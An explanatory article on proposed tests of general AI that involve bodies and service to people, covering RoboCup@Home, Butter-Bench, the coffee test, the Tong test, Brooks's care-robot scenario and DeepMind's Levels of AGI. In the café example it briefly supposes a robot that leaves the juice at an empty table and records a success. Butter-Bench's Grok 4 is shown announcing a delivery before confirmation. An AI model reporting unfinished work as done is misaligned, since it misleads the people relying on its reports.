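# Embodied and multimodal tasks as tests of general artificial intelligence

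## What these tests ask a machine to do

Researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a machine that could learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, but they have never agreed on a test for it. Many of the proposed tests need only a screen and a keyboard. Others put the machine in a body and give it a job among people, such as making coffee in a stranger's house or waiting on tables. Supporters of these physical tests consider success at them evidence of general intelligence because the jobs require many abilities at once. Some critics reply that a body has nothing to do with intelligence and that a machine may fail only because its robot body is poor. Others accept the jobs as useful tests of fitness for work, but not of general intelligence.

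### One order in a café

Suppose a robot is waiting on tables in a café it has never seen. A customer by the window asks for a small juice. The café sells two kinds, so the robot asks which one, hears "orange", goes to the counter, finds the bottle and comes back. Meanwhile, the customer has moved outside. The robot has to notice that she is gone, ask where she went, find her, hand over the bottle and wait until she confirms she has it.

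Taking the order requires perception, because the robot must pick out one voice in a noisy room and connect it with a person it will have to recognise later. Asking about the juice requires dialogue and some judgement about when to ask, because a robot that questions every word is about as unhelpful as one that guesses. Getting to the counter requires mapping the room while keeping track of its own position. At the counter, the robot needs perception again to tell orange juice from apple, and manipulation to lift one bottle without knocking over the others.

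The robot then finds the customer's chair empty. Its map still shows her table, so a robot that relied only on the map would leave the juice there and record a success. To do better, it has to make inferences about people: the customer ordered two minutes ago, she presumably still wants the drink, and somebody nearby may have seen her leave. It must then recover by replacing its old plan with a new one. The wait at the end also requires inference about people, because reaching the right table does not mean that the customer has her drink. The robot needs planning throughout the job to keep the steps in order and decide which to repeat when one goes wrong.

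The robot competition RoboCup@Home includes a task set in a real restaurant that the robot does not know. One team's notes on the task, titled *Restaurant*, list its stages: the robot must spot a customer who is calling or waving, reach the table without prior guidance, take the order while keeping eye contact, fetch the item from the kitchen bar and bring it back to the same customer. Robots can already do at least some of this. According to the University of Bonn's *Bonn's Domestic Service Robots Defend Their Title* (2026), the university's robots found their way through an unfamiliar restaurant and delivered orders at the RoboCup German Open in March 2026.

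The score sheet of the HRI 2024 Robot Challenge, a contest in human-robot interaction, assigns points to each step. A robot earns one point for greeting the diner, three for getting the order and repeating it back, and three for picking up the drink. It earns two bonus points if the bartender supplies the wrong drink and the robot notices and tells him.

*Butter-Bench*, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems) by Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), includes a case much like the customer who changes seats. A robot has to bring butter to someone in a building. In one task, the user has left the spot marked on the map, and the robot must see this through its camera and ask where the user is. In another, it must wait for the user to confirm the pick-up before it drives back to its charger. Six language models attempted each task five times. No model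 passed the missing-user task, while people steering the same robot by remote control always did. On waiting for confirmation, the models succeeded in 10% of runs and the people in 67%. One model, Grok 4, announced the delivery and set off for its dock six seconds later. Newer models may do better.

Sharrock and colleagues first designed the job as an end-to-end task, scored from start to finish. They split it up because the models kept getting stuck on the way to the kitchen, which left the later steps unscored.

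### The terms

A task is *embodied* if the machine does it by sensing and acting through a real or simulated body. It is *multimodal* if it combines several kinds of input or output, such as vision, speech, text and movement. Describing a photograph aloud is multimodal but doesn't require a body. The café job is both, and it is also an *embodied service task*, which joins navigation, dialogue and serving a person.

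Many current robots run two programs. The *planner*, now often a language model, decides what to do next, such as asking which juice the customer wants, going to the counter or picking up the bottle. The *controller* turns each decision into motor commands that set how far each joint bends and how wide the gripper opens. Sharrock and colleagues call the two parts "orchestrator" and "executor", and they built their trial to measure the planner alone. Their robot is a small wheeled machine without arms, with ready-made software for mapping and avoiding obstacles. The language model receives camera images and a map, picks one action from a short menu (drive, rotate, go to these coordinates, take a photograph, send a message), sees the result and picks again. A café robot that has to lift bottles needs a controller as well as a planner, so when it fails, the fault may lie in either part.

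*General intelligence* is harder to define. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, defines it as "the capacity for efficient cross-domain optimization", which means reaching goals in many different fields without wasting resources. It also describes an imaginary "Kludge AI" that bundles together the best specialised programs of the day. This system would be superhuman at a few things but would lack general intelligence, because it might not be able to apply what it learned in one field to another. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) sets the goal as a system with "the broad range of general intelligence found in humans". Whether that range includes bodily skill depends on the definition. The psychologist Howard Gardner,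 whose theory Adams and colleagues summarise, counts bodily skill as one of eight kinds of intelligence. MIRI's definition does not mention the body, though bodily skill could count as one of its domains.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A café robot might score well because it has an excellent gripper, and then the score would be a poor guide to its intelligence. In an essay published by the OECD, Ernest Davis points out that people who design tests for humans assume the test-taker shares the basic features of human intelligence, so a machine's score on the same test can mislead.

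*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a test gives the same result. With five runs per task, as in *Butter-Bench*, one lucky run raises a model's score on that task by 20 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on a task that required it to break a long route into short legs, but Sharrock and colleagues judged that it had no real grasp of the route. In their account, repeated failed attempts made the robot drift round a corner until the kitchen came within reach. The 60% is a weak measure of planning because it rests on only five runs and partly reflects this accidental drift.

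### Seventy years of proposals

The earliest of these proposals deliberately excluded the body. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing liked this arrangement because it drew "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. He saw no more reason to penalise a machine for its looks than to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may boast of their strength, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. At the end of the paper, Turing considered giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them, but he meant this as a way to build an intelligent machine, not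 as a change to the typed test.

Four decades later, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) argued in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* that people can do much more than exchange typed messages, since they also recognise, handle and describe real objects. His Total Turing Test therefore calls for a robot that can do everything people can do, among real objects and real people, in a way that a person could not distinguish from the way people do it. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, he later ranked such tests by level, with typed conversation as T2 and the full robot as T3. The philosopher Larry Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, found Harnad's reasons for this "robotic upgrade" unconvincing. A practical difficulty is that Harnad's standard covers all of human performance, including the café job, but does not specify which job an experimenter should set. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's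 Test, Then What?*, noticed a related paradox, which is that critics who find Turing's test too bound to language end up asking for something even more demanding.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test", in which programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress would be measured as the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably. A Foresight Institute post reproduces his sample of 22 job titles, which he was still using in lecture slides in 2008. The list includes receptionist, retail salesperson, tour guide, home health aide and dishwasher, but also proofreader, paralegal and computer programmer. Because the jobs are so varied, the fraction doesn't show which kinds a machine can do. A machine without a body could do several of them but none that involve carrying something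 to someone.

According to MIRI, Nilsson relaxed his test to require only the capability to automate a job, whether or not anyone actually automated it, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. MIRI leans towards his test but admits that it is a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of occupations. In a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson argues for one general-purpose system that can learn any of the jobs, rather than a collection of special-purpose systems.

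The best-known physical test comes from a 2007 interview with *PC World*, in which Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, doubted that any robot would ever manage to make coffee in a home it had not seen before. Two years later a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee to draw up a roadmap for the field, and J. Storrs Hall, one of the participants, turned the remark into a test. In his account, which appeared in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, the robot starts outside the front door. It has to ring or knock, explain itself to whoever answers, and wait to be invited in. The householder has agreed to the trial but has no connection with the robot's builders and no special knowledge of robots. The robot must then find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions,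 and will have to, but nobody may help it physically.

Hall thought the difficulty lay in the combination. In ordinary AI work somebody defines the problem beforehand, whereas this robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". He guessed that a ten-year-old could manage the task in the vast majority of homes after a week of instruction and practice. He noted that building a coffee maker into the robot would get around the difficulty, but he counted this in the test's favour. He reasoned that nobody who wanted only coffee would choose the harder way, so the only economical reason to attempt the task is to build a machine that can learn other household chores as well. That argument depends heavily on costs, which can change.

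The published roadmap by Adams and colleagues keeps Hall's scenario nearly word for word and adds social detail. The robot should respond properly if it has knocked at the wrong door, if nobody is at home or if the householder does not want it inside. It should follow a pointing hand to the kitchen and avoid colliding with the pets. Hall had called the task a *pons asinorum*, meaning a first serious hurdle, after the traditional name for an early theorem in Euclid that weak students could not get past. The roadmap instead calls it a "Turing test equivalent for embodied AGI", which suggests a final goal, although the same article treats Nilsson's employment test as the goal and the coffee test as one milestone on the way. In *AI*, a later Foresight Institute post, Hall treats the test as shorthand for how much complexity and adaptability a robot would need.

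The version of the coffee test that spread is shorter than Hall's. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) has the robot go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee by identifying the machine, working out the buttons and finding the coffee in the cabinet. MIRI repeats that wording. This version omits the householder, the introduction at the door, the question of how she takes her coffee and the serving. A robot could pass it in an empty house, so anyone who cites "the coffee test" as a test of dealing with people needs Hall's text.

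Ben Goertzel, who helped organise the Tennessee meeting, preferred that the field aim for a robot student that could enrol at a university, attend classes as people do and earn a degree under the same rules. Goertzel and Wigmore list this among the tests of whether AGI has been achieved. They list the coffee test among the measures of partial progress. Researchers disagree about every test in that second group, they report. Some believe that only a system close to AGI could pass it, while others expect a specialised program to pass it by some trick.

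Forecasters have since needed wording precise enough to settle a prediction. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a public forecasting site, requires, among other things, that a system assemble a 1:8 scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robot arms and written instructions. The system must also hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. These are separate trials, so a system could pass both without talking to someone while doing something for them.

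| Proposal | Moving | Talking | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game (1950) | No | Yes, typed | No |
| Total Turing Test (1991) | Yes | Yes | Yes, since people do it |
| Employment test (2005) | In some jobs | In some jobs | In some jobs |
| Coffee test, Hall's text (2009) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coffee test, short form (2011) | Yes | No | No |
| Robot student (2011) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forecasting question (2020) | Assembly by hand | Yes, in a separate trial | No |

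### What a good benchmark would need

Brandon Rohrer, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, approached the problem from the other end and asked what any AGI benchmark should be like before anyone chose a task. Rohrer, in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, gives seven criteria:

- **Fitness:** success on the benchmark solves the right problem.
- **Breadth:** success takes a wide range of problem-solving ability.
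- **Specificity:** the result is a number or a set of numbers, where Turing's game gives only a pass or a fail.
- **Low cost:** running the test does not use up much time, money or any other scarce resource.
- **Simplicity:** someone with a high-school education can understand a short description of it.
- **Range:** it gives meaningful results for primitive systems as well as for very advanced ones.
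- **Task focus:** the score depends on how well the system does the task, whatever method its builders used.

Rohrer offered the list as a rough proposal for others to improve. Fitness is close to construct validity. Task focus fits poorly with Nilsson's wish for a machine that learns its jobs, because a benchmark that ignores method will give full marks to a specialised machine that does the work. Only breadth can then exclude such machines, and a single job, even one as varied as waiting on tables, may not be broad enough. Reliability is missing from the list. This matters little for a test with fixed questions and an answer key, but it matters more for a test in a café, where the customers are different every day.

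## The case for testing general intelligence in the physical world, among people

Without an agreed test for AGI, people have to judge for themselves whether a machine has it. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, start from there and argue that a robot coping with everyday life would persuade more people than any exam could. They wrote soon after GPT-4 had done very well on the American bar exam. Their argument has five premises:

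1. No single objective test for AGI has general acceptance, so a machine will count as having AGI only once enough leading researchers agree that it does.
2. Superhuman play at chess, Go and video games has not persuaded them, because each program is narrow and small changes to the rules can defeat it.
3. High marks on a broad range of written exams have not persuaded them either, because the language models that earn those marks also invent facts and fail at common sense.
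4. Good results on written tests of common sense would persuade some people, but a written question leaves out much of the situation it describes.
5. A machine that learned and performed many everyday tasks in the real world, over a long period, would need common sense and a range of other abilities working together.

Tan and Jaiswal conclude that everyday work of this kind would be the most convincing demonstration of AGI. They predict that most discerning AI researchers will not be fully convinced until a robot has passed long testing in "live, uncontrolled interactions". In such conditions, events are partly random, happen in real time and never repeat exactly, so the robot has to keep sensing, deciding and acting as they unfold. Young children know far less than a language model, yet they do this for years without needing to be rebooted or retrained.

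The argument works by elimination, which leaves a gap. If chess and exams failed to convince people, it doesn't follow that a robot would convince them, since no robot has yet performed well enough to test this. Tan and Jaiswal also move from calling real-world performance the most convincing evidence to calling it a "truer and more definitive reflection of AGI". Those are different claims, because weak evidence can convince people. To close the gap, they offer the fifth premise, that everyday life draws on many abilities at once while chess and exams draw on few.

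### Whom text has convinced

Tan and Jaiswal wrote in 2023 that few people claimed AGI had already arrived. Musser recalls in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made that claim in an essay the same year, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) then argued in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that by reasonable standards it does. Part of the evidence was a typed Turing test in March 2025 in which, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual people.

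When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Both have a commercial interest in people believing this. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes two Australian specialists who reject the claim. Toby Walsh expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot, and Rebecca Johnson thought no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge either way.

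Success on text and on screens has convinced some researchers, so the third premise is no longer true as Tan and Jaiswal stated it. Their reasons for it have weakened too. Chen and colleagues report that language models invent facts less often than they did, and point out that people also confidently assert false memories. The prediction about a majority of researchers is harder to check, because individual statements don't show what most researchers think, and a defender can use the word "discerning" to discount anyone who was convinced too soon.

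The first premise has held up better. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) still finds "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single test. If he is right, a robot trial cannot be that test either, and its supporters can claim at most that it would add evidence that on-screen tests cannot provide.

### Needing a body and needing to show one

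Tan and Jaiswal argue that AGI needs a body and that demonstrating AGI requires one. They use the first claim to support the second, but either could be true without the other. The public might want to see a machine run a kitchen even if it had become intelligent without a body. Or a machine might need years of bodily experience to become intelligent, then be able to demonstrate its intelligence through text alone.

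The definition of a body even differs between the two claims. Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment allows "a physical or virtual environment", so a character in a simulated house has a body, but for the demonstration they want a robot in the real world.

They give three reasons why AGI needs a body. One is that people mostly want AGI for general-purpose robots, which they call the clearest but perhaps least interesting argument. It shows that AGI would be less useful without a body, not that it would be impossible. Another is that a system cannot plan a route unless it knows what makes a route feasible, which depends on physical facts such as the headroom and the load a floor can bear. This is true, but an engineer can learn both from a drawing without visiting the building, and a machine might be able to do the same.

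The remaining reason is that a sentence records only one interpretation of reality. "Pork belly can be eaten" assumes that someone has cooked it and that the eater has no allergy or religious objection. Any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on somebody having eaten one of a similar shade, but that somebody need not be the machine. People rely on other people's reports about which mushrooms are poisonous, and language models have made surprisingly good use of such reports. *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column that otherwise stresses the importance of physical sensation, describes the models as "far more grounded than critics expected".

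Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who founded and chairs AMI Labs, argues that training on text alone will never be enough, DoNews reported in November 2026. He compares the data used to train a large language model with what a child sees. The model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to about 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve delivers about two megabytes a second, which also adds up to roughly 100 terabytes. The child has therefore taken in as much data by sight alone as the model has from nearly all the public text on the internet.

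The equal totals prove less than they seem to, because each second of vision mostly repeats the one before, whereas text is already condensed. Thorbecke's own example, the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller, also complicates the comparison. Keller became highly intelligent without that stream of images, though her breakthrough came when her teacher spelled "water" into one hand while she felt water running over the other. In any case, LeCun's argument is about how to build an intelligent machine and doesn't address how to test one.

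Chen and colleagues object to the whole requirement, arguing that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner replies that Hawking did have a body. He thinks the real concern of the requirement's supporters is that an intelligent system must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. That reading is sensible, but it weakens the requirement considerably, because a program that operates someone's computer also gets feedback from what it does.

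Tan and Jaiswal anticipate the related objection that navigation and motor control belong to robotics, and that AGI concerns only high-level learning, planning and reasoning. They answer that the same argument would also exclude vision and language, and that decades of early AI research showed how much of the difficulty disappears when researchers reduce a problem to abstract reasoning. This is a good reason to test abilities together, though it doesn't establish which of them count as intelligence.

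Robert French makes the most direct objection to a physical demonstration. He agrees that experience of the world matters, but argues in *Peeking behind the screen* that typed questions can reveal whether the respondent has had it. The interrogator asks about associations that people build up over a lifetime without noticing, for example whether it would be worse to bite on tin foil or to hear a fork scrape across a plate. French believed such questions could expose even physical differences between a person and a machine, which would make a harder test involving bodies unnecessary.

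French also held that no computer without human experience could pass a rigorous typed test. GPT-4.5's result counts against him, though he could reply that the judges were not rigorous enough. *React to This (RTT)* (2025) starts from the view that the typed test "may be considered passed" and proposes testing how machines react to people without words. A judge spends one minute with a robot, trying to push it to its limits, and then decides whether a hidden person was controlling it. Chen and colleagues treat the typed test as only the first tier of evidence. Their next tier includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, but they see no reason to require a body.

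### The Tong test

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail what a test with bodies and people should contain. The name comes from the Chinese word for "general". The paper proposes testing machines in what it calls dynamic embodied physical and social interactions, and lists five characteristics to look for.

The first characteristic is an unlimited range of tasks. Peng and colleagues argue that if 100 tasks are too few to make a system general, then so are 101, and so on for any number. The second is that the machine sets its own tasks. A household robot should notice a crying baby even if nobody has trained it for one, and it should not sweep up a hundred-dollar bill lying next to spilled coffee. To choose tasks well, it needs values that agree with human ones, so that it doesn't hand sharp scissors to a small child who asks for them. It also needs to understand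 causes, meaning the physical and social laws that determine which actions will work. The last characteristic is embodiment, which Peng and colleagues justify mainly by saying that AGI exists to serve people and must be able to take part in their lives.

They define a task as a pair, T = (φ_initial, φ_target). Each φ is a set of situations that count as the same for the task, written φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i, i = 1, …, k}. Here s is a complete state of the world, each f_i measures one feature of it, and t_i is the value that feature must have. They need sets because a living environment never returns to exactly the same state. For the café order, one target feature might be the distance between the bottle and the customer's hand, which must be zero. The colour of her coat and the number of other people in the room can be anything.

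Physical features describe the world itself, such as where an object is, while social features describe what somebody believes about the world, expressed as probabilities. The test therefore requires both physical and social interaction. If a robot puts the juice on the right table while the customer is outside, it achieves the physical target but leaves her believing that it forgot her order. A test that scored only the position of the bottle would not detect her mistaken belief.

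The scoring covers five abilities (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning) as well as values, each with five levels. Peng and colleagues base the ability levels on milestones in infant development, expert judgement and how AI has developed. The value levels run from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. One task can involve several levels at once. In their example, clearing a table needs vision and values at level 2, and motor skill and reasoning at level 3. The result is six scores, one for each ability and one for values, and each score is the highest level the machine completes in that dimension.

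To measure values, the examiners put the machine in a scene and give it no instructions. If a cup is dangerously close to the edge of a table, they watch whether the machine moves it. But a machine might move cups because its makers trained it on cups, in which case the action would be weak evidence that it values safety in general.

The claim about unlimited tasks has a similar problem. By the same reasoning, no number of grains of sand could make a heap, and no finite exam could show that a person is generally intelligent. Peng and colleagues concede that nobody can run infinitely many tasks and propose a finite sample of representative combinations. They would generate new scenes for every trial so that a machine cannot succeed by repeating what worked before. They would also bring in human users through virtual reality to make some scenes less predictable. These measures deal with memorisation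 fairly well, but they don't show how large the sample must be.

The Tong test also gives less support to testing in real places than Tan and Jaiswal would want. Peng and colleagues would accept either a real or a virtual setting, and they chose a virtual one to get many tasks at a reasonable cost. Their remark that language models are confined to language is much less accurate now that GPT-6 Astra can fill in forms and navigate websites on a person's computer. They also remarked that such models do not set their own tasks. Chen and colleagues still agreed with this in February 2026, though they denied that intelligence requires setting one's own tasks.

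### Brooks's care worker

Tan and Jaiswal describe everyday tasks in general terms, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks works out what one job would demand. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay that predates today's language models, he imagines a robot that lives with an ageing man and helps him stay in his own home for ten or twenty years.

The robot must first identify who is in the house, telling apart relatives, friends, regular tradespeople, couriers and people it should not let in. It will often have little evidence. If someone leaves one room and a person in similar clothes comes out of the next a minute later, the robot may have to conclude from the clothes alone that they are the same person. It also has to remember what stays constant about each person. Brooks complains that his bank's cash machine has asked him at every visit for thirty years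 whether he would like to use Spanish, and a robot that kept repeating questions like this would be unbearable to live with.

The robot also needs a model of what each person knows and ought to know. When Rodney's daughter arrives, the robot might whisper that he is cranky today because of a reaction to his medicine. It should change how it talks to a grandchild who was a baby when the robot arrived and is now a doctor. As Rodney declines, the robot may have to change whose instructions it follows first.

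The housework requires judgement as well as dexterity, because the robot has to throw away a used tissue it finds on the floor but keep a sock. To show Rodney an object, it has to imagine what he can see from where he sits. Later he will start to forget nouns, and the robot will have to work out what he means by "the red thing over there" in changing light. It will also have to judge when encouraging him to do something for himself helps him and when it is unkind.

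Eventually the robot helps Rodney in the bathroom and lifts him out of bed. He is frail and may move unexpectedly, and talking to him will no longer always help. One morning the robot notices that his pyjamas are wet, and he asks it not to tell his children or his doctor. Brooks expects a truly intelligent robot to weigh Rodney's privacy against his health and explain its decision, whereas an early model would apply a fixed rule. Throughout, the robot must fit its own charging and maintenance around his schedule.

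Brooks wants this job to replace the Turing test because doing it well would guarantee a broader competence than conversation does. He admits that he gives no score and compares the job to a doctorate, which nobody earns through a single multiple-choice test. Examiners would have to keep challenging the robot and judge it over many years. People do assess carers in much this way, but this method does badly on two of Rohrer's criteria, a numerical result and low cost.

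His second proposed test is a further difficulty for anyone who cites him in favour of embodied tests, because it involves a planner that runs entirely in the cloud. The planner has to design the world's first dialysis ward without being told that patients get bored, that visitors need somewhere to sit or that bad traffic may delay several patients on the same day, so it has to know enough about people to think of these things. Brooks considers this as good a test as the care worker, and says he could equally well have chosen other occupations. He values complex jobs with human consequences. The care worker must also handle objects and a living person, and the dispute is over whether that measures intelligence.

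### Toy blocks and Moravec's observation

The computer scientist Charles Ortiz proposed a much smaller test that a laboratory could run in an afternoon. Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016), in *Beyond the Turing Test*, summarise his physically embodied Turing test as covering four aspects of intelligence: language, perception, reasoning and action. A sidebar to Marcus's *Am I Human?* (2017) describes two tracks. In the construction track, a robot builds a structure from a pile of parts by following spoken, written and illustrated instructions, much as people assemble flat-packed furniture. In the exploration track, it gets toy blocks and a series of open requests, such as to build a wall, then a house, then a garage attached to the house. At the end of each track, the robot explains what it did.

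Ortiz also proposed a version closer to Turing's game. As Science (2015) reported, a machine and a person would each use a robotic arm, for example to play with a toy, while talking about what they were doing, and a judge would rate how human the machine seemed. The robot in *AI or Human?* (2025) later took a similar test, an embodied verbal Turing test in which it approached people, talked to them and collected packages.

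Ortiz thought his test almost impossible to game unless the internet came to hold instructions for building everything ever built. Language models have since brought us close to that, because they train on internet text and can produce instructions for many things. This weakens the part of his test that checks whether a machine knows what to build, but it helps a robot much less with fitting two parts together. Ortiz considered the test's main drawback to be that it is tedious to run and hard to automate. Virtual reality would help, but he considered it only an approximation, since a real object might slip or a breeze might catch it.

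In 2017 the sidebar rated the difficulty as "science-fictional", although Ortiz was asking only for what children do routinely. The roboticist Hans Moravec is known for the general observation that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he explains that computers do arithmetic with as few switching operations as possible, while people do it laboriously, so early computers seemed brilliant at it. They did poorly at vision. On a machine running a million instructions a second, a single image filled the memory and a serious analysis took hours, whereas human eyes and brains do something far more elaborate many times a second.

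Supporters of physical tests take this to mean that exams overstate machines' abilities and that everyday tasks reveal what they lack. LeCun repeated the point in Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, though any teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. The comparison somewhat understates the teenager's training, because by LeCun's own estimate the teenager has taken in sixteen years of visual data before the first lesson.

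A more serious objection is that a task can be hard for machines without being a mark of general intelligence. A cat crosses a cluttered room better than most robots do, but few people would call it generally intelligent in the human sense. Moravec's explanation also suggests that part of the gap came from a shortage of computing power, and computers have become far more powerful since. Tan and Jaiswal would answer that they propose testing a whole day of ordinary tasks, in which any emergency may require any human ability, rather than walking or seeing alone. Their case therefore depends on how machines perform when they have to combine abilities.

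### Problems that arrive together

Descartes gave an early version of this argument in the seventeenth century. In the passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test*, he grants that a machine might do some things better than people. But he argues that each part of a machine serves a particular action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument", so no machine could have enough parts to act well in "all the contingencies of life".

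The modern argument does not need his view of reason. Suppose the café's designers think of ten complications, such as a customer who moves, a blocked aisle, a wrong drink from the bar and a change of mind. They can write a separate test for each, but a robot that passes all ten might still fail when complications occur together. There are 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, 45 of them pairs. For example, the customer may move *and* change her mind, so that the robot must decide whether to look for her or go back to the counter first. She creates this problem without meaning to, and she may well add an eleventh complication that nobody listed.

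One objection is that a robot can fail a long job even if it has no special difficulty combining its abilities. If it gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will finish the whole job only about 60% of the time. Experimenters could distinguish accumulated errors from difficulty combining abilities by also testing each step separately. If those tests predicted that the robot would finish 60% of its jobs and it finished only 30%, the shortfall would be evidence that combining the abilities was itself hard.

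Another objection is that the interesting combinations may occur too rarely for a trial to include them. Most customers order something simple and stay in their seats. If an awkward combination comes up once in 500 orders, a trial of 50 orders has about a one-in-ten chance of including it. A scripted test could include it every time. Tan and Jaiswal insist on an extended period and Brooks on many years, and both requirements make sense as answers to this objection, though they are expensive. But scripts contain only what their writers or software can generate, which is why Peng and colleagues wanted human users in some of their scenes.

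Supporters also argue that live tasks are harder to memorise. A language model may have seen an exam question, or one very like it, during training, but it cannot have seen this customer asking for this drink today. In the same discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin notes that a large enough table of prepared answers could pass any typed test without intelligence. In principle, though, an even larger table could match every camera image to a movement, so testing a system in a body does not fully rule out prepared responses. A company could also train a robot on recordings of thousands of café visits, after which a new order would differ only in its details.

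Freshness doesn't require a body either. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a program into unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions, and the program must discover the goal. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median person. This result greatly weakens an example Tan and Jaiswal cited in 2023, of game-playing programs that broke down when someone changed the rules.

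The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't regard the score as proof of AGI, and neither does the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the result impressive but expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He published that forecast on the day of the model's release, before he could try it on such tasks.

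## The case for leaving the body out of the test

In 2022 Marcus himself included a physical job among five tests of AGI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. The other four need only a computer, and many researchers would drop the cooking. They accept that cooking in a strange kitchen is hard, but they think that only the mental part of the job bears on intelligence and that a test can measure that part without physical cooking.

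### Levels of AGI

The best-known version of this view is in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper compares nine definitions of AGI, including Marcus's, and draws six principles from them. The third is "Focus on Cognitive and Metacognitive, but not Physical, Tasks". Cognitive tasks here are non-physical ones, and metacognitive tasks include learning something new and knowing when to ask for help. The paper says that physical ability "increases a system's generality" but is not a prerequisite for AGI. On this view, asking the café customer which juice she wants is evidence of general intelligence, and a system does not have to be able to lift the bottle to count as AGI.

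"Levels of AGI" sorts systems by performance and by generality. A "Competent AGI" does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult. An "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. In 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT an "Emerging AGI", one level below Competent. A robot that waited on tables better than 90% of waiters and did nothing else would be an "Expert Narrow AI".

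Another of their principles counts against trials in real cafés. They want a definition to depend on what a system could do, not on whether anyone has deployed it, because deployment brings in legal and social obstacles unrelated to ability.

Morris and colleagues give rather weak grounds for their third principle. They observe that most definitions leave out physical tasks and that machines' physical abilities lag behind their other abilities. A supporter of embodied tests can answer that this lag is a reason to measure physical ability, not to ignore it. Morris and colleagues also concede that a machine may need experience in a body to learn some cognitive tasks, although an examiner could still test the result on a screen. Their fifth principle also conflicts with leaving physical tasks out, because in it they call for realistic tasks that people value, even when these are hard to automate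 or score, and serving a customer fits that description well.

Their grid also has no place for the extra generality that they grant to physical skill. It has two columns, narrow and general, so a machine that can do any desk job is placed in the same column as one that can also cook. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this two-way split and proposed five levels of generality instead. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) sets out a rival five-level scale for robots. Even its first level requires a sufficiently robust physical body, so a chatbot could never reach it.

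### A score out of 100

Morris and colleagues described what a benchmark should be like but did not propose one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) came closer. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and uses a model of human abilities from psychology to break that standard into parts.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after three psychologists, comes mainly from factor analysis, in which researchers give many people many short tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. If people who are good at mentally rotating shapes also tend to be good at imagining folded paper, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. A century of this work produced a model with three layers: many narrow abilities, such as induction; a smaller number of broad abilities that group them,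 such as visual processing; and general intelligence, which covers them all.

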